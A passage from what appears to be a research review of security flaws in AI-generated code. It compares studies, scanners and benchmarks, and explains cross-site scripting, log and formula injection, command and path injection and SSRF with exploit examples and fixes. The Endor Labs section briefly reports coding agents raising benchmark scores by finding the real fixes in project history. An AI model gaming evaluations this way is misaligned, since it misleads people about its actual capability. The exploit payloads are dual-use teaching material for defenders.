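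The zeros in the team's chart of the ten leading weakness types are also odd. DeepSeek-Coder has no cases of a weakness that Qwen has 8,214 times, and humans have none of an XML-handling flaw that each model produced thousands of times. The chart may show a zero where a type falls outside an author's own top ten, in which case the true numbers are small rather than zero.

Two studies of more recent coding agents reach opposite conclusions. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, examined pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from December 2024 to July 2025. Five commercial agents opened most of them, and people working on some of the same projects opened the rest. Kraishan searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for patterns that suggest one of eight CWE types. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones.

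None of the eight types was significantly more common in the agents' code, and two were less common. Fixed passwords or keys appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones, and code that runs text as instructions appeared in 0.2% and 0.8%. However, the human group had only 1,225 pull requests, so 0.8% is about ten of them. With counts this small, the study could easily miss a moderate difference in a type such as cross-site scripting.

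In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep before and after each saved change in sessions that programmers had agreed to record, and counted the new findings. There were 0.47 per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, which they call vibe coding, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. The findings included path traversal, command injection and SQL injection.

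The human figure may be too low. The rate for all code is 0.13. This is so close to the human rate that vibe-coded changes can have made up at most about 6% of the lines, even though 41% of sessions were vibe coded. Some human changes may have included large imported or automatically created files, which would add many lines but few findings. People may also use vibe coding for different tasks, such as starting a new web application.

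Rates like these can't be compared reliably across studies. Cotroneo and colleagues' totals imply about 7 findings per 1,000 lines of human Python, nearly 60 times the human rate in SWE-chat, although both teams used Semgrep. Secure Code Warrior's new index compares its models with two older SWE-chat figures, 0.08 for human code and 0.76 for unreviewed AI-assisted code, but warns that they aren't directly comparable with its own. Baumann and colleagues have since updated the SWE-chat results, and the gap between human and unreviewed AI-assisted code has shrunk from almost tenfold to about fourfold.

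### The CWE Top 25 as a baseline

MITRE's annual list of the most dangerous weaknesses covers software in general. The latest edition, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (December 2025), draws on vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and June 2025. It ranks cross-site scripting first, SQL injection second, path traversal sixth, operating-system command injection ninth and code injection tenth. Half of the top ten would therefore count as validation and encoding failures if weaknesses were grouped by missing defence. CWE-20, improper input validation, is only 18th, down from 12th the year before.

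The list is not a simple count. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), each type's score is:

score = frequency × severity × 100

MITRE scales frequency and severity from 0 to 1. The most frequent type, with a frequency of 1, would score 50 if its severity were 0.5. A type with a frequency of 0.6 and the highest severity would score 60 and rank above it.

The list also doesn't describe purely human code, because AI tools were already in wide use during the period it covers. It is still a useful check, since much of the software with CVE records is older than these tools. Cross-site scripting and command injection rank high both on the list and in some counts of AI code, so their frequency in AI code may not be specific to models.

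Sensitive data in log files is missing from the Top 25, but it probably isn't a problem specific to AI, because it also ranked first in the human-written Java functions in Cotroneo and colleagues' study. Scanners find it easily, but it may be less likely to get a CVE number because an attacker usually needs access to the log before they can use a password in it.

### How the scanner, the tasks and the language affect a ranking

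A scanner can report only the weaknesses it has rules for. Schreiber and Tippe ran CodeQL with both its code-quality and security rules, so unused variables came first in their count. Cotroneo and colleagues also found 14,408 unused variables in ChatGPT's Python, but they used a separate tool for general defects and left these out of the security count. Command injection therefore ranked first in that count, with 13,419 cases.

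A badly written rule can distort a count even more. Kraishan at first looked for path traversal with a pattern that also matched relative imports, which are ordinary lines that load code from another folder in the same project. These often contain `../`, as path traversal attacks do. This inflated the number of path traversal findings about 150-fold, until Kraishan limited the rule to code that opens files. Scanners also have few rules for business-logic errors, so these barely appear in any of the rankings.

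The choice of tasks matters most in laboratory tests. In an early and widely cited test of GitHub Copilot, Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 programming scenarios based on MITRE's Top 25. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* points out that such a set-up tends to produce a high proportion of insecure code. According to CIO Influence, the security company Veracode also chose 80 tasks for their known potential for weaknesses.

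Choosing tasks this way is reasonable for measuring how often a model makes a mistake when a task makes that mistake possible, but it is little help in finding which weaknesses are most common in everyday code. Suppose a test has 60 tasks that query a database and 10 that write to a log, and a model makes a mistake in 20% of the database tasks and 80% of the log tasks. SQL injection ranks first, with 12 cases to 8, even though the model is four times as likely to make a mistake in a log task.

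Realistic tasks have a similar effect. A model has many chances to log a password when it writes an application that handles logins and payments, but none when it writes a program that sorts photographs. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave identical requests for automation scripts to ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. Of the 17 vulnerability classes they found, 14 appeared in code from at least two of the chatbots and nine in code from all three. They conclude that the risk depends on the type of task, not the model.

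Which weaknesses are possible also depends on the programming language. A C program can overflow a buffer, but ordinary Python code can't, because Python checks the buffer's bounds automatically. Six of the Top 25 are memory errors of this kind. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code* surveyed earlier work and found that memory problems were more frequent in generated C and C++ than in other languages.

 

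*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) also cites a test of nine models by Tihanyi and colleagues, in which at least 62% of the C programs were vulnerable. *How secure is AI-generated Code* (2024) describes the test, which checked 331,000 C programs with bounded model checking, a mathematical method that explores everything a program can do within a fixed number of steps. The method is good at finding memory errors but would not find cross-site scripting, which needs a web page.

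Schreiber and Tippe left C and C++ files out of their analysis, partly because incomplete C code may not compile, so buffer overflows could not appear in their ranking. C and C++ made up 40% of the Copilot files they had collected, more than any other language. In Pearce and colleagues' test, about 50% of the C programs and about 39% of the Python programs were vulnerable, according to *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025).

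### Vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Researchers at Georgia Tech's SSLab avoid some of these problems by starting from vulnerabilities already found and repaired in real software. *About Vibe Security Radar* describes their public tracker, which collects security advisories and looks for the change that repaired each vulnerability. It traces the repaired lines back through the project's history to the change that introduced the mistake, then checks that change for signs of an AI tool, such as a line naming Claude Code as co-author. Finally, it uses a language model to assess whether the change caused the vulnerability.

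The latest total on Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is 78 AI-linked vulnerabilities between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, 43 of them of high or critical severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly number rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

AI's share of vulnerabilities can't be calculated by dividing 78 by the 46,831 advisories the tracker had scanned, because only 24% of them had a fix the researchers could trace and many AI tools leave no mark in a project's history. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register that an earlier total of 74 was a lower bound. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao gives the example of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that AI tools seem to have largely written. It has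 more than 300 security advisories, but the researchers could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 because most of the traces were gone.

The tracker breaks cases down by severity, AI tool and programming language, but not by CWE type. The researchers could add that breakdown, because the language model also records the type of each vulnerability. Of the ten recent cases on the tracker's front page, three let people get around permission checks and one is cross-site scripting. The others include path traversal, server-side request forgery and a flaw that lets a file use up all the memory when a program unpacks it. Five of the ten are in OpenClaw, so this small sample largely reflects the mistakes in one project.

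## Missing output encoding in web pages, logs and spreadsheets

Missing output encoding causes cross-site scripting, log injection and spreadsheet formula injection. Of all the types in Wang and colleagues' study, spreadsheet formula injection had the highest AI share. The dangerous characters and the fixes differ between web pages, logs and spreadsheets.

### Cross-site scripting

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a page that greets visitors by name. The model might write this JavaScript, which runs in the visitor's browser:

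```javascript
const name = new URLSearchParams(location.search).get("name");
document.getElementById("greeting").innerHTML = "Welcome, " + name;
```

The first line takes the name from the page's web address, and the second puts it on the page. Because the code uses `innerHTML`, the browser reads the name as HTML, the language of web pages. If the address ends in `?name=Ana`, the page greets Ana. If the name is `<img src=x onerror=alert(1)>`, the browser tries to load an image called x, fails, and runs the `onerror` code, which opens a box showing the number 1. Security testers use this box because it harmlessly proves that the browser ran their code. An attacker could use the same flaw to read the page or act as the visitor.

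The repair is to change one word:

```javascript
document.getElementById("greeting").textContent = "Welcome, " + name;
```

The page now welcomes a visitor with a very strange name, brackets included.

Even within a single web page, the right encoding depends on where the text goes. This Python code makes a link from an address that a user has entered in their profile:

```python
return '<a href="' + escape(website) + '">My website</a>'
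```

The `escape` function replaces angle brackets, quotation marks and ampersands, which is enough for text between two tags. But a user can enter `javascript:alert(1)` as their website address. It contains none of those characters, so `escape` leaves it unchanged, and if the page links to it, the browser runs the code when somebody clicks the link. The program therefore also needs to validate the address, for example by checking that it begins with `https://`. Inside a block of JavaScript, HTML encoding is wrong because the browser doesn't turn `&lt;` back into a bracket there.

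### Log injection

Programs keep logs so that people can later find out what happened. Many logs have one event per line, and a model might record a failed login like this:

```python
logging.warning("Failed login for %s", username)
```

An attacker can send a username that consists of `ana`, a line break and `WARNING:root:Backup completed`. Most login boxes don't accept line breaks, but anybody can send one straight to the server. With Python's standard settings, the log then contains two lines:

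```
WARNING:root:Failed login for ana
WARNING:root:Backup completed
```

No backup took place. A real attacker might forge entries to hide a break-in or to blame it on someone else.

The code looks reassuringly like a parameterized query, but the logging library just pastes the name into the message. One repair is to replace `%s` with `%r`, which makes Python write the name as it would appear in source code:

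```python
logging.warning("Failed login for %r", username)
```

The line break becomes the two characters `\n`, so the whole attempt stays on one line. HTML encoding would not have helped, because it leaves line breaks unchanged. `%r` doesn't escape the image tag from the greeting page, so a company that displays its logs in a browser also has to encode the text for HTML.

### Spreadsheet formula injection

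Many business applications have a button that exports data as a CSV file, a text file with commas between the cells. The code is usually short:

```python
writer = csv.writer(file)
for customer in customers:
    writer.writerow([customer.name, customer.email])
```

If a customer registers under the name `=1+1`, an employee who opens a file containing that name in a spreadsheet program sees the name as 2. A malicious formula could show a link that sends the email address in the next cell to the attacker's website when the employee clicks it.

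Python's `csv` library does encode the data, but only for the CSV format. It puts quotation marks around a name that contains a comma, for example, so that the name stays in one cell. Quotation marks don't stop a formula, because the spreadsheet program removes them before it looks at the cell's first character. The usual repair is to put an apostrophe in front of any text that could begin a formula:

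```python
def as_text(value):
    risky = ("=", "+", "-", "@", "\t", "\r")
    return "'" + value if value.startswith(risky) else value
```

Unlike the other two repairs, this one can damage data. An international phone number begins with a plus sign, so it gets an apostrophe too, and another program that imports the file will treat the apostrophe as part of the number. The encoding suits files that people open in a spreadsheet but not files meant for other software, and the function that writes the file often has no way to determine which it is producing.

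### Why ordinary tests miss the mistake

A test that checks whether a web page greets Ana will pass with or without output encoding, because encoding leaves the name "Ana" unchanged. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) makes the broader point that safe and unsafe code often produce the same result for typical inputs.

Everyday use doesn't expose the mistake either. Somebody who writes "I <3 cake" in a comment sees exactly that on the page, encoded or not, because the name of an HTML tag has to begin with a letter. The equivalent mistake in SQL is much easier to notice, because a name with an apostrophe, such as O'Reilly, causes an error that somebody has to fix. With HTML, people are more likely to notice too much encoding than too little. If two functions both encode O'Reilly, the page shows `O&#x27;Reilly`, which a user will probably report.

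A large share of AI-generated code can work and still be insecure. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a test in which Ilya Kabanov gave 200 tasks to four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the security flaw the task was designed to test. For every model, at least 47% of the answers worked but had the flaw. Checkmarx, which sells application security products, paid for the research but said it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions.

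### Veracode's test series

Veracode, which sells code scanners, has tested models for two of these three mistakes since 2025. According to Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025), the test consists of 80 tasks. Each is a function with part of its code missing and a comment in the gap that describes what the code should do. There are five tasks for every combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four CWE types:

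- cross-site scripting (CWE-80)
- log injection (CWE-117)
- SQL injection (CWE-89)
- broken or risky cryptographic algorithms (CWE-327)

In the published example, a function connects to a database, and a comment describes the query to write, which selects every column from the `users` table for the supplied ID. The model can paste the ID into the query or use a parameterized query, and either will fetch the right user.

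The instructions don't mention security. Veracode argues that programmers concentrate on what the code should do and don't always realise that a request has security implications. It also left out surrounding code, because if a file already contains database queries, a model will probably write its own in the same way. Veracode's own scanner checks every function that compiles, and the security pass rate is the share of tasks in which the model wrote the secure version.

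Veracode doesn't check whether the functions do what the task asks, so a model could pass a database task by leaving out the query. The company checked a small sample by hand and found this was extremely rare.

The next table gives the results by type. The Spring 2026 figures come from Veracode's update, and the July figures from its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) reports the October figures from a Veracode post of 29 October. The averages column is a simple calculation from the four types.

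| Results | Cross-site scripting | Log injection | SQL injection | Cryptography | Average of the four types | Headline pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13.5% | 12.0% | 80.4% | 85.6% | 47.9% | 55% |
| Spring 2026 | 15% | 13% | 82% | 86% | 49.0% | 55% |
| July 2026 | 15% | 12% | 83% | 87% | 49.3% | 56% |
| October 2026 | 18% | 12.6% | 83.7% | 87.4% | 50.4% | 62% |

The gap in pass rates between weakness types is very large and has hardly changed. In 2025 Veracode thought that models were getting worse at avoiding cross-site scripting and log injection. That decline hasn't continued, but the improvement is small. The pass rate for cross-site scripting rose from 15% to 18%, which with 20 tasks per type means that each model passes about half a task more on average.

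### Why the headline and the categories disagree

Since each type has the same number of tasks, the headline pass rate should be close to the average of the four types. It has been six or seven points higher in most rounds, and in October the difference grew to almost twelve. Vonk noticed the October mismatch and found that the headline rate matches the average of the 18 models' scores, 62.1%, while the four languages average 52.9%. Vonk suggests that Veracode may weight the results or have different numbers of tasks per category, but the company doesn't explain the difference.

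Another possibility is that the headline and the breakdowns cover different models. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the press release for the July results, gives average pass rates of 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for general-purpose models. No mixture of those two groups can average the headline figure of 56%. The breakdowns may include older models from earlier rounds, which would pull their averages below those of the newest models.

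The October scores support the same conclusion. The 18 models averaged 62.1%, or 49.7 passes each on 80 tasks. Even if they passed all 40 tasks on SQL injection and cryptography, they must also have passed at least 9.7 of the 40 on cross-site scripting and log injection, or 24%. The published pass rates for those two types, 18% and 12.6%, average 15.3%. Unless Veracode has changed the number of tasks or weights them unequally, those rates can't describe the same 18 models, and the newest models are better at encoding than the rates suggest.

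Vonk points out that some of the headline rise from 56% to 62% may come from stronger models joining Veracode's list, which grew from 11 models in July to 18 in October. The three-point gain in cross-site scripting would add less than one point to an average of four equally weighted types.

The best score has risen by one percentage point in a year, from GPT-5 Mini's 72% to the 73% that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol reached in October. That difference is less than one task out of 80. Veracode (2026) called the 73% a "record" and gave the previous high as 68%, but its infographic for the July results, *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), mentions GPT-5 Mini's 72%.

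Veracode has a commercial interest in these results, since low pass rates help it sell its products. It chose the tasks, used its own scanner to determine what counted as a flaw, and recommended several of its products as the solution in its July press release. According to Vonk, the company concluded in October that a mid-tier model combined with Veracode's scanner beats a top model whose code nobody checks, which could well be true.

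### Judging a function without its caller

A function that looks unsafe may receive only text that the calling code has already made safe. Vonk found two such cases on his own website. The search page uses `innerHTML` in one place, on the assumption that the search library has already encoded the text and added only the highlighting. The waiting-list sign-up code accepts an email address only if it has no spaces or line breaks, so nobody could use an address to forge a log entry. Vonk had to trace the address through the program to confirm this.

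Veracode acknowledges that the models in its test "have no way of determining" which variables need cleaning, since they see only one function. Preventing SQL injection and using cryptography securely are easier because the secure version is always right. For example, a parameterized query works just as well when the input is harmless.

This doesn't fit well with how Veracode chose its tasks. It left out path manipulation because a model can't know which file paths an application should allow. By the same reasoning, it could have left out cross-site scripting and log injection.

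The scanner also had little context, because it checked the same completed function. If the code showed that a variable came from a user, the model could have used that information too. If it didn't, the scanner must have treated the variable as unsafe, and some of the flaws it reported might be harmless in a real program. Veracode doesn't explain which of these happened, and it may vary between tasks.

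Veracode's scanner also follows data from one function to another without accounting for the order of statements or the conditions under which they run, which could matter here. If a function rejects any username with a line break before writing to the log, the scanner might still report a flaw. SQL injection results would be less affected, because a parameterized query looks different from an unsafe one. Veracode says the scanner is very accurate for all four types, but it didn't review the findings by hand.

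Even so, it is reasonable to expect a function to encode its own output. The code that writes a name to a web page, a log or a spreadsheet shows where the name will end up, while the calling code may not. A model also doesn't need to trace a username to its origin before writing `%r` instead of `%s`, because the change does no harm to an ordinary name. Web pages are a little harder, because encoding causes visible errors if the text is already encoded or contains formatting that the page should display. But in most cases a model could encode the text without seeing the calling code.

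Some models evidently do encode text. To score 72%, GPT-5 Mini must have passed at least 43% of the tasks on cross-site scripting and log injection, even if it made no mistakes on the other two types. The low average rates are therefore better evidence that models habitually leave text unencoded than that they can't encode it. The rates don't measure how often attackers could exploit the code.

In 2025, Veracode thought it unlikely that language models would ever be able to trace data through a large application. Its test can't show whether that's true, because it uses models on their own, while coding agents can open a project's other files and look up where a function gets its data. But access to the whole program doesn't guarantee that a model will encode output. The whole applications in Secure Code Warrior's July test still averaged 1.7 cross-site scripting findings each.

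### Frameworks that encode by default

Many tools for building web pages now encode text automatically. In React, a widely used JavaScript library, `<p>{name}</p>` displays the name as plain text. A programmer who wants the browser to read it as HTML has to use a property called `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, which is hard to type by accident. Because the shortest code is the safe code, a model can avoid cross-site scripting by imitating ordinary React programs, without tracking where the name came from.

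Vonk thinks this is why cross-site scripting results have improved, as models are trained on more recent code and learn its safer practices. He also cites Chris Wysopal, Veracode's co-founder, who told TechTarget that a model needs to identify which inputs come from users and where they go. Wysopal thinks the gains in cross-site scripting don't yet prove that models can do this.

Logging libraries mostly do the opposite. The shortest call writes the text as it is, and the programmer has to remember to encode it. Vonk attributes the flat results to the lack of a safe function to call, which means a model has to follow the data through the whole application. The missing default seems more important than the difficulty of tracing data, since a program that encoded every value it logged would be safe without any tracing. Some logging systems already do something like this by writing each entry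 as JSON, a structured text format in which a line break inside a value becomes `\n`. If more programs used these systems, models might get better at avoiding log injection by copying the usual code.

How frameworks affect Veracode's results is still a guess. In Veracode's test, the models complete a function that someone else started, so they may not be free to use a framework that encodes output for them. A better test would give models the same request twice, once in a project whose templates encode by default and once in a project where they don't. It should include links as well as plain text, because many templates that encode angle brackets still allow `javascript:` addresses.

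## Unchecked input in database queries, commands, file paths and web requests

Besides displaying or logging a user's text, a program can put it into a database query, an operating-system command, a file name or the address of a web request. Unchecked input in any of these can harm the server itself.

SQL injection has a standard fix, the parameterized query, which fits in the same line of code and works in any application. To handle file paths and web addresses safely, a program needs a rule about which ones it may use, and people who ask a model for code rarely state one. If models mostly reproduce familiar code, they should avoid SQL injection fairly well and do worse with paths and addresses.

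### Queries, commands and formulas

Putting a question mark in the query and supplying the surname separately fixed the SQL injection vulnerability in the phone-number program. Most database libraries offer something similar, according to CodeQL's *Database query built from user-controlled sources*.

The repair doesn't work for column names, because the question mark can stand only for a value. If a shop's customers can choose how to sort their orders, the program has to write the column name into the query itself, so it should accept only names from a fixed list.

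Command injection (CWE-78) also has a short repair. Both of these Python lines use a program called `grep` to search a folder of notes for the user's text:

```python
subprocess.run(f'grep -r "{text}" notes', shell=True)   # unsafe
subprocess.run(["grep", "-r", "-e", text, "notes"])     # safe
```

The unsafe line passes the whole command to a shell, which runs anything between `$(` and `)` before it starts the search. Searching for `$(rm -r notes)` therefore deletes the notes. The safe line starts `grep` directly, without a shell, and passes the search text as a single argument. The `-e` stops `grep` from treating text that begins with a hyphen as an option.

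In code injection (CWE-94), the program runs the user's text as code. Python's `eval(formula)` works out `2 * (3 + 4)`, but it would also run `__import__("os").remove("orders.db")`, which deletes a file. If the text should only be data, such as a JSON list of numbers, the programmer can replace `eval` with `json.loads`, which reads the list without running anything. There is no such simple replacement if users need to enter formulas, so someone has to decide what a formula may contain and write or find a parser that accepts nothing else.

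### File paths and web addresses

Suppose a program lets people download songs by name:

```python
path = os.path.join("songs", name)
```

This looks as if it keeps the file inside the `songs` folder, but it doesn't. The name `../orders.db` leads out of the folder, and if the name is a full path such as `/etc/passwd`, `os.path.join` drops `songs` altogether. A safe version works out the final path and then checks it:

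```python
folder = Path("songs").resolve()
path = (folder / name).resolve()
if not path.is_relative_to(folder):
    abort(404)
```

Here the file must be in the `songs` folder, a rule that a model could reasonably infer. It would have more trouble inferring whether each user should have access only to their own songs. CodeQL's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression* recommends validating user input before building a path with it, but the programmer still has to decide what counts as valid.

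The danger also depends on the library. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* gives an example of path traversal in Go, where a model's code saves an uploaded PDF under the filename sent with it. Since version 1.17, released in 2021, Go's standard library has removed folder paths from uploaded filenames, so `../../orders.db` reaches the program as `orders.db`. The attacker can't write outside the uploads folder but can still overwrite another user's file that has the same name.

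Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) is harder to prevent. Cankurt (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Security Study 2026*, asked models for code that accepts a web address, fetches the page and returns its title, description and image, so that a chat application can show link previews. The request doesn't mention which addresses are allowed. The simplest way to fetch the page is this:

```javascript
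const page = await fetch(req.query.url);
```

The server will then fetch any address it can reach, including ones on the company's internal network. If the application needs only a few known sites, the repair takes a few lines:

```javascript
const url = new URL(req.query.url);
if (url.protocol !== "https:" || !allowedHosts.has(url.hostname))
  return res.sendStatus(400);
const page = await fetch(url, { redirect: "error" });
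```

The `redirect` setting matters because a permitted site could otherwise send the server on to an internal address.

A chat application can't use a list like this, because people share links to all sorts of sites. Instead, it has to look up each site's numerical address and check that the address is public. It then has to connect to that same address, since an attacker who controls the site's name could give a different answer to a second lookup. It also has to repeat the check for every redirect. A program that refuses every internal address won't work for a company that wants previews of pages on its internal wiki.

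### Attacking generated programs

A scanner usually has no information about an application's rules either. CodeQL's *Uncontrolled data used in network request* lists the precision of its request forgery rule as medium, while the SQL injection rule is rated high. Some researchers therefore run the generated code and attack it.

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests code for both function and security. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) uses the same benchmark, which has 119 tasks covering 31 CWE types in five languages. A program fails the security test only if it behaves insecurely when attacked, not merely if it resembles unsafe code.

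*BaxBench* (Vero and colleagues, 2025) went further by testing whole back ends, the parts of web applications that run on the server. Models wrote 28 applications in each of 14 frameworks. The researchers sent each program ordinary requests to check that it worked, then attacked it. The attacks were also web requests, so the same ones could be used on every framework. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote working programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs.

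Writing the attacks by hand takes hours, so *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to design 40 new applications and write the attacks. The system keeps an attack only if it succeeds against a vulnerable version of a program and fails against a repaired one. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had the best results, produced working programs for 83% of the tasks. Its programs worked and also withstood the attacks in only 36% of the tasks, so more than half of its working programs were vulnerable.

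Even these scores may be too high, because a vulnerable program passes if the tests don't include an attack that would break it. When von Arx and colleagues used their new attacks on Claude 4.5 Sonnet's programs for the 28 original applications, the share that worked and withstood attack fell from 60% to 44%. They inspected all 71 new attacks and judged only one unsound, but left out attacks that exhaust a server's memory because these often flag a server as vulnerable when it is only busy.

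Newer results still show that working code isn't always secure. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (October 2026), attacks succeeded against 9 of 26 working BaxBench programs generated by asking a model directly. For coding agents, they succeeded against 7 of 23 in one framework and 6 of 24 in another. The requests didn't mention security.

Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* (2026) reports much lower security scores on tasks from real projects. The coding tool Cursor with GPT-5.5 had the best score, 24%, although 84.9% of its solutions worked. Endor Labs sells security software, but the tasks come from SusVibes, a Carnegie Mellon benchmark of 200 tasks across 77 classes of vulnerability. Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* (2026) says some agents had improved their scores by finding the real fixes in a project's history, so the company added a check for such cheating.

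### Which weaknesses persist

The table breaks these overall scores down to show which weaknesses are responsible. It gives how often each attack succeeded when Von Arx and colleagues tried it on the 28 original applications, calculated from the pass rates they report for each weakness in each application.

| Weakness | Applications attacked | Working programs | Programs that failed | Failure rate |
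|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (89) | 12 | 1,395 | 77 | 5.5% |
| Command injection (78) | 5 | 678 | 46 | 6.8% |
| Code injection (94) | 1 | 146 | 29 | 19.9% |
| Path traversal (22) | 9 | 1,143 | 258 | 22.6% |

Path traversal succeeded about four times as often as SQL injection. The gap may be even wider, because 45 of the 77 SQL injection failures come from one application, Compiler. Without it, the failure rate is 2.5% for SQL injection and still 21% for path traversal.

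The success rate of path traversal also varies between applications. It worked against 48% of the song downloaders but none of the 40 programs that extract text from zip files. An attempt to run a command through the search box of a file-search application, much like the `grep` example, failed against all 174 working programs.

The 40 new applications give similar results for SQL injection. Sixteen of them are tested with an SQL injection attack, and in 14 of those at least 93% of the working programs withstood it. One exception is QueryableBudgetLedger, where 29% failed. Its name suggests that users can build their own queries, which might involve parts of a query that a question mark placeholder can't replace.

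Code injection was a bigger problem in some applications that process formulas or templates. It succeeded against 26 of 98 programs that calculate statistics from a user's expression and against 71 of 79 programs for an application called TemplateForge.

The path traversal results for the new applications are harder to believe. In five of these applications, fewer than 8% of programs passed, and one of them is a registry of unit conversions, which has no obvious reason to open files that a user names. Three of the paper's authors and a colleague reviewed a sample of the attacks and agreed with the CWE label only 81% of the time, so some of these failures may belong to another type.

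These rates also include results from weaker models. The team tested 14 models, some as old as GPT-4o, and gave the five without a reasoning mode three attempts per task and the others one. Those five therefore wrote well over half of the programs, although fewer of theirs worked.

Cankurt's study from February 2026 covers newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but uses static analysis. Six models each answered 89 requests that didn't mention security. Five scanners produced 1,173 findings, of which 175 remained after a review. Server-side request forgery was the most common, with 32. There were 10 or 12 cases of path traversal (the article gives both numbers), seven of command injection and four of code injection. The article's breakdown of injection weaknesses doesn't include SQL injection, although Cankurt mentions that DeepSeek V3 often pasted text into queries.

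Command injection ranked higher before the review. Many of the calls the scanners reported passed the command as a list, without a shell, as in the safe `grep` line.

The high count for request forgery partly reflects the choice of tasks, since Cankurt wrote prompts for every category in OWASP's 2021 list, which gives request forgery its own category. But all six models produced cases, with four from GPT-5.2 and five or six from each of the others. Cankurt suggests that GPT-5.2 may have learned from code with better address checks, but a difference of one or two cases is too small to show that. Some models did write thorough checks for internal addresses, and the review removed findings where they had.

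Path traversal and server-side request forgery most clearly persist, but the evidence for request forgery is weaker because neither BaxBench nor its successor tests for it. Adding a link-preview application to these benchmarks would help. Recent models mostly avoid SQL injection in new back ends, but not always in other settings. They failed 18% of the SQL tasks in Veracode's Spring 2026 test.

### What CWE-20 findings consist of

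The most common weakness in some counts, including the one in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code*, is CWE-20, improper input validation, which is much vaguer than these four types. The paper's CWE-20 findings in JavaScript and Java come from a CodeQL alert for untrusted data that reaches an external API, meaning a function defined outside the project's own code. According to CodeQL's help text, the tool doesn't filter these results, so that a reviewer can check every case. Many of them may therefore be harmless.

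In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4.1 looks up a user with a parameterized query. In another, o4-mini passes an email address to a parameterized command that deletes a newsletter subscriber. In both, the CWE-20 alert points to the line that supplies the user's input, which is also the line that prevents SQL injection. The second program doesn't check that the input looks like an email address, but if it doesn't look like one, the database finds nobody to delete. A stranger might be able to unsubscribe somebody else, but checking the format wouldn't prevent that.

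CodeQL also uses CWE-20 for validation that exists but doesn't work. Its *CWE coverage for JavaScript and TypeScript* includes rules for incomplete checks of a web address's host name and scheme. For example, a program might try to restrict links to one site with `url.includes("example.com")`, but `https://attacker.net/?example.com` passes this check. If the program then fetches that address, the mistake is a real vulnerability.

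Other cases involve a missing check on the length, range or type of a value. Whether the omission matters depends on what the program does next:

- **Length:** A program might accept a name of ten million characters. This does little damage if the server or database rejects oversized text, but without any limit, an attacker could fill the disk.
- **Range:** A visitor might ask a shop to show a billion products on one page. If the shop sells fifty, the visitor gets fifty. If it has millions, the request could use up the server's memory.
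- **Type:** A program might expect text but receive a structured value, which some databases treat as an instruction.

The last of these can let an attacker take over an account. This line finds the user who has asked to reset their password, in a MongoDB database:

```javascript
const user = await users.findOne({ resetToken: req.body.token });
```

The reset token is a secret code sent by email. If the program accepts JSON, an attacker can send `{"$ne": null}` in place of the code, which MongoDB interprets as "not equal to nothing". The query then finds any user who has a reset token, and the attacker can choose a new password for that account. Checking that the token is text would prevent this. The flaw could go under CWE-20, but CWE-943, which covers unsafe data in database queries generally, describes it better.

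CWE-20 remains a vague category even in attack-based tests. Von Arx and colleagues report that 34% to 48% of working BaxBench programs failed a CWE-20 test, depending on the framework the team used to develop the attacks. The 48% figure conflicts with their results for individual applications. Only seven of the 28 applications have a CWE-20 attack, and those seven account for 26% of the working programs, so the share couldn't reach 48% even if all of those programs failed. The individual results imply about 19%.

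The failure rates also range from 17% for a product catalogue to 97% for an application that joins PDF files. When nearly every program fails, the attack may depend on a limit that the request never stated. A successful attack is easier to define for path traversal, because the attacker can try to retrieve a random code that the researchers hid on the server.

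## Risky functions, weak cryptography, fixed secrets and unchecked arithmetic

A program can handle all user text correctly and still be insecure. It might store passwords in an easily cracked form, sign its login tokens with a guessable key, or reserve too little memory for its data. In these cases the code calls the wrong function, or the right one with an unsafe setting. In the GitHub study by Wang and colleagues, code quality and risky APIs accounted for 20.6%, and weak password hashing (CWE-916) had the second-highest AI share of any type.

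Many of the unsafe settings are normal in example code. A tutorial has to run immediately on the reader's computer, so it uses a made-up password and a fixed key. A real application with the same settings also runs and passes ordinary tests.

### Passwords and random numbers

A website should store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that can't be turned back into the password directly. At login, the program hashes what the visitor types and compares the results. A model might write this:

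```python
stored = hashlib.sha256(password.encode()).hexdigest()
```

SHA-256 is a good way to check that a file hasn't changed, but it is too fast for passwords. There are about 309 million possible passwords of six lowercase letters. An attacker who steals the hashes and can calculate a billion per second will get through all of them in a third of a second. A safer function repeats the work many times:

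```python
salt = os.urandom(16)
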